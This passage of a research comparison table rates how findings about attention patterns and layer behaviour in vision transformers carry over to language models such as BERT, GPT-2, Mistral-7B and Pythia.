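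| Offset heads are common in early layers. | Previous-token heads occur in BERT and GPT-2, and BERT also has next-token heads. Most of those in BERT are in early layers. | Strong |
| Many ViTs have a local phase in the first half, followed by wider attention. | GPT-2 has a similar dip, but the mix of near and distant attention hardly changes with depth in Mistral-7B. | Partial |
| Some patches attract attention although they show little. | Separators and first tokens attract much of the attention in BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. | Strong for doing nothing, weak for storing information |
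| Training changes the order of local and global layers. | Training affects which layers have the most useful features, but Skean and colleagues did not compare attention distances. | Weak |
| Features progress from colours and textures to objects. | Lad and colleagues propose stages from local context to prediction, but words already have meaning at the input. | Weak |
| Lower layers approach their final features with relatively little data. | The earliest layers of Pythia settle early in training. | Partial |
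| ImageNet categories are easiest to read near the end of most ViTs. | Intermediate layers are often best for text tasks, as they are in the autoregressive image model AIM. | Opposite for most ViTs |
| Removing local heads does great damage in video models. | Removing global heads does more damage in LLaDA, on a task that requires distant evidence. | Conflicting, with different tasks and methods |
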